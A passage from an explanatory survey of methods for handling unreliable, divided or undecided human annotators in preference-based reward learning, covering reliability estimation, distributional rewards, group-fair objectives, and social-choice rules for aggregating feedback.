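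Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, estimate reliability before fitting any reward, from how often annotators agree with one another. If errors are independent, two people agree more often than chance only because both tend to be right. Let $q_i$ be annotator $i$'s accuracy and $c_{ij}$ be twice their rate of agreement with annotator $j$, minus 1. When each answer is equally likely to be correct,

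$$c_{ij}=(2q_i-1)(2q_j-1).$$

If annotators 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 58%, and 2 and 3 agree 56%, the values of $c$ are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Then $(2q_1-1)^2=0.48\times0.16/0.12=0.64$, so $q_1$ is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for $q_2$ and 60% for $q_3$, without anyone checking whether the answers are correct. With more annotators, the method takes its voting weights from the leading eigenvector of the matrix of these agreements.

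Chhan and colleagues simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 annotators, with 100 crowds of each size. Most annotators had error rates between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority in about 90% of crowds, usually by 0 to 4 percentage points. The gain was largest when annotators' reliability varied most. In training runs with a crowd chosen for its large gain, the weighted vote also produced better agents on all three robot tasks.

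However, this requires every annotator to label every pair. Fifteen people could instead label fifteen different pairs, and the study doesn't test which use of their time is better. The independence assumption is also doubtful for clips, since people tend to get the same difficult pairs wrong. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. It alternates between estimating each annotator's pattern of errors and estimating the true preferences, then gives more weight in training to labels with reliable support.

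If the database doesn't record who answered, the remaining option is to make the reward less sensitive to bad labels. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) have the network encode each step as a normal distribution before predicting its reward. They heavily penalise departures from the standard normal distribution, so the network distinguishes between steps only if the labels strongly support it. They also average several networks, giving more weight to those whose encoding of a step is furthest from the standard normal, which they treat as a sign of confidence.

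The 100 simulated annotators shared one reward but differed in randomness, short-sightedness, rate of mistakes and readiness to call a tie. On a walking robot, their labels cut PEBBLE's score roughly in half, from about 1,000, and the new method recovered nearly all of the loss. The method needed a strong penalty. On a running robot, raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 10 to 100 increased the score from around 200 to 400 to nearly 600. But the method cannot give a careful annotator's labels more weight than a careless one's, because it has no information about who gave which label.

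*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels, including crowdsourced ones from 100 annotators. It trains four reward models that share part of one network, and a router that sets each model's weight based on the whole clip. On six sets of recorded robot movement, policies trained on this mixture scored 83.5 on average (the paper prints 84.3, which doesn't match its own scores), compared with 77.4 for the same design with a single model. On five robot-arm tasks, with labels from ten annotators, the mixture averaged 74.6% and the single model 73.4%, but the mixture did worse on two of the tasks.

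A larger model might do better for reasons unrelated to the annotators, so the most useful test kept the number of labels fixed and varied how many people supplied them. The two designs performed about equally with ten annotators, but with 100 the single model did much worse, while the mixture's score hardly changed. This suggests that the mixture helps with differences between annotators, though it doesn't show whether they differed in how careful they were or in what they preferred. The router's input includes the clip but not the annotator's identity, so the mixture still gives one reward to a clip that two people judge differently.

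### When dissent looks like unreliability

Methods that estimate reliability can't check answers against the true reward, so they rely on how well an annotator agrees with other annotators or with the reward learned so far. Someone who disagrees for a good reason can therefore look careless or hostile. Suppose three annotators want a robot to walk slowly and a fourth wants it to walk fast. A method that allows negative $\beta$ will probably assign a negative value to the fourth, and training then treats each fast clip they choose as evidence for slow walking. The more consistently they answer, the more they strengthen the preference they oppose. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say that inverting someone's labels is appropriate only if all the annotators share a goal.

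Choosing whom to ask can exclude people in a less visible way. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* warns that estimates of $\beta$ could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, so the system rarely consults some groups. Filters on individual labels have a similar problem. On three of the five robot-arm tasks, Yuan and colleagues found that a version of RIME did worse than a simple reward model with no filter. They suggest that it discarded labels on ambiguous pairs.

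Agreement patterns can sometimes reveal a dissenting group. Chhan and colleagues simulated 11 annotators who wanted a hopping robot to move forward and four who wanted it to jump high. Early in training, when the robot tended to do one at the expense of the other, the voting weights separated the groups, with the boundary near zero. Once the robot had learned to do both, the two groups gave much the same answers and the weights no longer separated them. The method can therefore find dissenters only if the clips require a choice between the two goals. An annotator who disagrees with the majority on only a few clips still gets a positive weight, slightly lower than the others', and so would one who shares the majority's goal but makes a few more mistakes.

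## Annotators who want different things

If three annotators want a robot to walk slowly and a fourth wants it to walk fast, how it should walk depends on whose preferences the labels should represent. Knowing how careful each annotator is isn't enough to settle it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three answers. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority of their own, as representatives of the wider population.

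### Whose preferences the labels carry

| Role of the annotators | Whom to recruit | What disagreement means | Can the designers overrule them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | people who judge as the designers would | someone has misread the designers | yes |
| Evidence about a fact | people who know the subject | someone is wrong | with better evidence |
| Evidence about a community's views | a representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | the community is divided | with better evidence |
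| Authority | a random, representative group | people want different things | rarely, once they have agreed to be bound |

The first row describes a case in which assuming a single overseer is defensible. The contractors who compared clips of the Hopper in 2017 had written instructions on what counted as good, so they were answering on the researchers' behalf. The designer is then the only overseer, and a contractor who answers differently has made a mistake. Models of reliability suit this situation, and turning away annotators who disagree with the researchers is ordinary quality control. Coyne places InstructGPT in this category because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences".

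The defence works only if the designers agree on what they want and tell the annotators. But the researchers in Stiennon's group often disagreed with each other, and Bai and colleagues left their annotators to interpret "helpful" and "harmful" themselves, so those annotators had no answer from the designers to reproduce.

Some questions also shouldn't be left to the designers. Coyne would let them choose a chatbot's tone, since it is their product and nobody else has much of a claim. But whether a medication dose is correct is a matter of fact, and whether a word is offensive depends on what a community thinks. For political controversies, Coyne wants a representative group to decide whether the chatbot should take a position at all. Coyne uses the term "misattribution" for when a company picks annotators who agree with it and presents their labels as the public's judgement, which lets it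 keep control while seeming to share the responsibility.

Coyne recommends a separate pipeline for each quality, with its own annotators and instructions, but leaves open how to weigh the qualities against each other. If the labels are meant to represent a divided public, the developer also has to decide how to handle the disagreement.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep a single reward model but have it predict a range of scores for each response, a method they call distributional preference learning. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean $\mu(a)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(a)$. If an annotator prefers response $a$ to response $b$, the loss is

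$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model expects $a$ to win 92% of the time. Standard deviations of 2 lower this to 64%. A second version gives a probability to each of a fixed list of scores, so it can represent a response that half the annotators love and the other half hate.

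A mediocre response and a divisive one may both win half their comparisons, but the mediocre one beats bad responses and loses to good ones, while the divisive one wins about half the time against either. The model can therefore distinguish them without information about the annotators. In the earlier simulation, where people disagreed only about options above 0.8, it correctly gave those options a wide range. However, the formula treats the two scores as independent, even though the same annotator judges both responses.

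The researchers then trained reward models on the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels from Bai and colleagues. They tested the models on the same 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks and on ordinary comparisons of helpfulness. The cautious reading scores each response at the 1st percentile of its predicted scores.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Picks the more helpful response |
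|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best result cuts the number of pairs with a harmful choice from 47 to 25. The improvement comes from the caution, because without it both versions did worse than the standard model. The researchers scored existing responses and didn't train a chatbot on the new scores, so the test doesn't show whether a chatbot trained that way would find harmful responses that the model wrongly gives a narrow range.

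The predicted ranges are also useful as a warning. The researchers calculate

$$r^2=\frac{\text{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\text{Var}[\mu(a)]+\text{E}[\sigma(a)^2]},$$

the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves account for. With the normal distribution, it was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone, but only 0.53 for the mixture. A developer who saw such a drop after merging two datasets would have reason to look for conflicting standards.

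A cautious chatbot avoids any response that some annotators dislike. Developers want this for jailbreaks, but it would hurt the poorer students in the college example. The chatbot would leave out the grant information because the low end of the range reflects the majority's mild dislike of it.

### Averaging over groups

Shirali and colleagues aim for the average of people's rewards, because under mild conditions only weighted averages are unaffected by the constants that comparisons leave undetermined. Since anonymous labels can't reveal this average, the developer has to know something about the annotators. The least demanding method needs to know only which labels came from the same person, not who that person was. Pairs of labels from one person help to show how much rewards vary between people. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average reward gap between two responses, $V$ its variance across people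 and $s$ the logistic function, the share of people who prefer the first response is roughly

$$s(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,s''(\bar\Delta)\,V.$$

DPO normally leaves out the second term. In a simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. The approximation works when disagreement is moderate, but it fails in the college example, where $\bar\Delta$ is 1.2, $V$ is 19.4 and the formula gives an impossible share of −16%.

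The most demanding method needs an answer from every type of user on every pair, and trains only on the pairs where all of them agree. Suppose five users answer the grant question, and the information costs four of them 1 point each but gains the fifth 10. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a unanimous answer favours the information are $e^{-4+10}$, or about 403 to 1. The average across the five users also favours the information, but the pooled labels do not.

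But all five agree only about once in 190 attempts, nearly always because the four who dislike the information choose it by mistake. The result therefore depends on how people make mistakes. If each answer also has a 10% chance of being random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, 65% of the unanimous answers favour leaving the information out.

Shirali and colleagues prove that methods that train the policy directly cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types of user, whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, any loss that reliably finds the best policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. In their test on a language model, training on unanimous answers raised DPO's agreement with the true average from 67.4% to 71.7%. They redrew the simulated answers to each pair until all three types agreed, so the test does not account for how hard unanimous answers are to collect.

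They suggest a more practical method: fit a reward model for each type of annotator, average the models' scores and relabel the data with the result. The developer has to know or infer each annotator's type. Small groups can still lose, because if 5% of people want something that lowers everyone else's score by 1 point, it has to raise each of their own scores by more than 19 points for the average to rise.

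### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train the policy for whichever group is doing worst. If $r_u$ is the reward function of group $u$, the policy maximises

$$\min_u\,\text{E}[r_u(x,y)]-\kappa\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0),$$

where the second term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The developer has to know which labels came from the same person and choose the number of groups, but doesn't have to know who belongs to which. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their answers, refits each model to its own annotators, and repeats. Each update of the policy then serves the group with the lowest predicted reward.

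GPT-4 simulated the annotators in the main experiments. When two groups with opposing preferences were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, the model correctly predicted 71.6% of its choices but only 42.0% of the second group's, which is worse than chance.

The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the starting model's. The first number in each cell is for the group that is the majority in the last column.

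| Groups | MaxMin | One reward, equal groups | One reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Second pair | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Third pair | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Each rate comes from only 50 prompts, so any single difference could be luck, but the minority did better with MaxMin in all three pairs. The majority did no worse, which suggests that one answer could largely satisfy both groups. That was certainly possible in the paper's smaller experiment, where 80% of users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Neither experiment shows how much harm the rule does when helping one group means harming the other.

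The undetermined constants become a problem when groups really conflict. In the college example, suppose that leaving out the grant information is worth 0 to everyone, while showing it is worth −1 to richer users and 10 to poorer ones. The worst-off group gets −1 if the chatbot shows the information and 0 if it doesn't, so under the rule the chatbot leaves it out. Now subtract 10 from all the poorer users' rewards, which changes none of their choices. The worst-off group then gets −1 with the information and −10 without it, so the chatbot shows it. Comparisons can't determine how well off each group is to begin with, so someone has to decide. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine policies using less compute, adds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

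### Several reward functions at once

Ana, Ben and Cara's preferences formed a cycle that no single reward function could represent. Three equally weighted reward functions, one for each person's ranking, reproduce the cycle exactly. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues build such sets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) without knowing who gave which label. For each pair of responses, the total weight of the reward functions that favour the first response should match the share of people who do. The developer needs several people's answers to the same pair, which most preference datasets don't keep.

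The reward functions are trained one at a time, each fitted to the part of the split that the earlier ones miss. If 70% of people prefer the first response, a single reward function that always ranks it higher has a squared error of $0.3^2=0.09$, while two functions weighted 0.7 and 0.3 can have zero error. On four datasets, sets of two to four reward functions had lower average errors on new prompts than any single function of this kind could achieve. Improvement tapered off at around six functions. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 70% split, but a policy that maximises its reward will give the majority's response nearly every time.

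The reward functions needn't correspond to anyone's actual views. Suppose people split evenly on every pair among A, B and C. Half might rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so that nobody likes B best. Or half might rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, so that B is the favourite of half the people. Pairwise comparisons can't distinguish these two populations. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit, and note that asking people to rank longer lists would reveal more.

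Each reward function trains its own policy, and the developer still has to decide which one a user gets. The system can show several answers, let users choose a policy, or draw one at random according to the weights. With a random draw, a student who needs the grant information would see it about one time in five. Showing several answers works for text, but a robot arm can open a door in only one way at a time. For highly contested topics, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

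A developer can also provably remove reward functions that disagree strongly with the population while losing little accuracy. This is meant to exclude extreme views, but it can exclude an ordinary minority. Suppose 90% of people hold one view on every pair and 10% hold the opposite. The minority's reward function disagrees with a randomly chosen person 90% of the time, nine times as often as the majority's. Deleting it raises the average squared error by only 0.01 but leaves a tenth of the population unrepresented.

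### Choosing the rule openly

All of these methods contain a rule for combining preferences. So does the standard pipeline, which ranks options roughly by Borda count, though nobody chose that rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the standard loss a "hidden ballot box". Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should choose the rule deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions. They expect this to be fairer, to catch problems that a narrower group would miss, and to make people more willing to accept the system.

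Their example of 23 voters ranking three options shows how much the choice can matter. Four voters rank the options A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A.

| Rule | How it works here | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second: C gets 25, B 24 and A 20 | C |
| Instant runoff | C has the fewest first places and drops out, then A beats B by 12 to 11 | A |
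| Ranked pairs | the majorities form a cycle, so the narrowest one (A over B) is ignored | B |

A fourth rule, called maximal lotteries, assigns each option a probability of winning. It chooses the probabilities so that no single option would, on average, beat an option drawn from the lottery in a majority vote. For these 23 voters, B would win 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) discusses this rule's connection to Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF.

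Conitzer and colleagues describe two ways to apply a chosen aggregation rule in training. In the first, several people rank the same responses and the reward model learns from their combined ranking, which multiplies the number of labels needed by the size of the group. In the second, a model learns to predict each person's ratings from their characteristics, and the rule combines the predicted ratings for a sample of people that matches the population. This takes fewer labels, but it requires personal information and relies on predicted ratings for people who never labelled anything.

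The rule also affects whether people have a reason to lie. Suppose three people rate a response 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, and the system uses the average, which is 5. The first person can bring the average down to 4 by answering 0, which moves it closer to the 3 they think the response deserves. If the system uses the median, the result is 6 whether they answer 3 or 0. No reasonable voting rule removes such incentives in every situation.

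One objection to using voting theory here is that its classical results concern a short list of candidates, while the options in alignment are settings of a model's many parameters. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) makes this point and tries to address it by comparing models through their effects. Voting on individual responses is easier, but the reward model still has to generalise to responses nobody has voted on, and the voting rule's guarantees may no longer hold when it does.

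*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that some preferences shouldn't count at all. It proposes that developers start from a non-negotiable minimum standard, even though this excludes many preferences people really have. But people disagree about the minimum too, so someone has to decide what it contains. Coyne makes a more practical objection that a rule for combining labels can't undo choices made earlier, such as recruiting only people who agree with the company or asking a question that each annotator reads differently.

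These objections limit what an explicit rule can achieve, but they aren't reasons to leave the rule implicit, because the standard pipeline also has to generalise from a few responses and depends on who answered and what they were asked. An explicit rule at least lets the people it disadvantages see why and argue for a different one.

### Labels without a settled preference

Every rule for combining preferences assumes that the labels express preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels do not. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and may answer differently a few months later.

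Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot replies from 0 to 100. One annotator gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 reflected no preference. In another 14, people seemed to have formed a view on the spot, for example about a neutral answer that could look either balanced or evasive. They attributed four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled opinion. Since they selected cases where the scores differed, these proportions don't show how common such labels are.

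In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, again from 0 to 100. The less consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts and raised the average harm rating. Inconsistency therefore can't be treated as random error that cancels out.

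It is harder to say whether the filter removed noise or dissent. Some of what it removed must be noise, since one annotator rated two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0, although they differed only in wording. The filter tests annotators against their own answers, which is fairer to dissenters than testing them against the majority, because someone who firmly believes that most prompts are harmless will keep giving low ratings and pass. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter probably didn't remove one recognisable group.

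But the measure can count careful judgement as inconsistency. PluriHarms annotators rarely answered the same question twice, so the researchers compared ratings of similar prompts. In four of the seven pairs they studied most closely, one prompt was worse than the other. An annotator who ranked such a pair correctly but rated the prompts 16 to 30 points apart still counted as "marginally inconsistent".

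The scale may explain part of the difference in harm ratings. An annotator who gives nearly everything 100 can hardly be inconsistent, while one who uses the middle of the scale can vary in both directions. If more people cluster at the top than at the bottom, the consistent annotators will look stricter even if every annotator has a preference. Removing any group of annotators also changes some close verdicts, so the 18.6% should be compared with the effect of removing the same number at random.

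The filter probably removes some real opinion along with noise, especially from people who are torn. Someone who calls a prompt harmful three times out of four has a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be reasonable. They also leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward models. Conitzer and colleagues raise a more political worry, that people could use such corrections to discard inconvenient feedback. If a filter consistently moves verdicts in one direction, that suspicion is warranted until someone has asked the excluded people identical questions again and confirmed that they contradict themselves.

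How much this matters depends on the annotators' role. A designer who wants help applying their own standard can drop annotators who apply it inconsistently, and someone collecting evidence about a fact can give unreliable annotators less weight. But if the annotators represent the public, being undecided is no reason to exclude them, because much of the public is undecided too.
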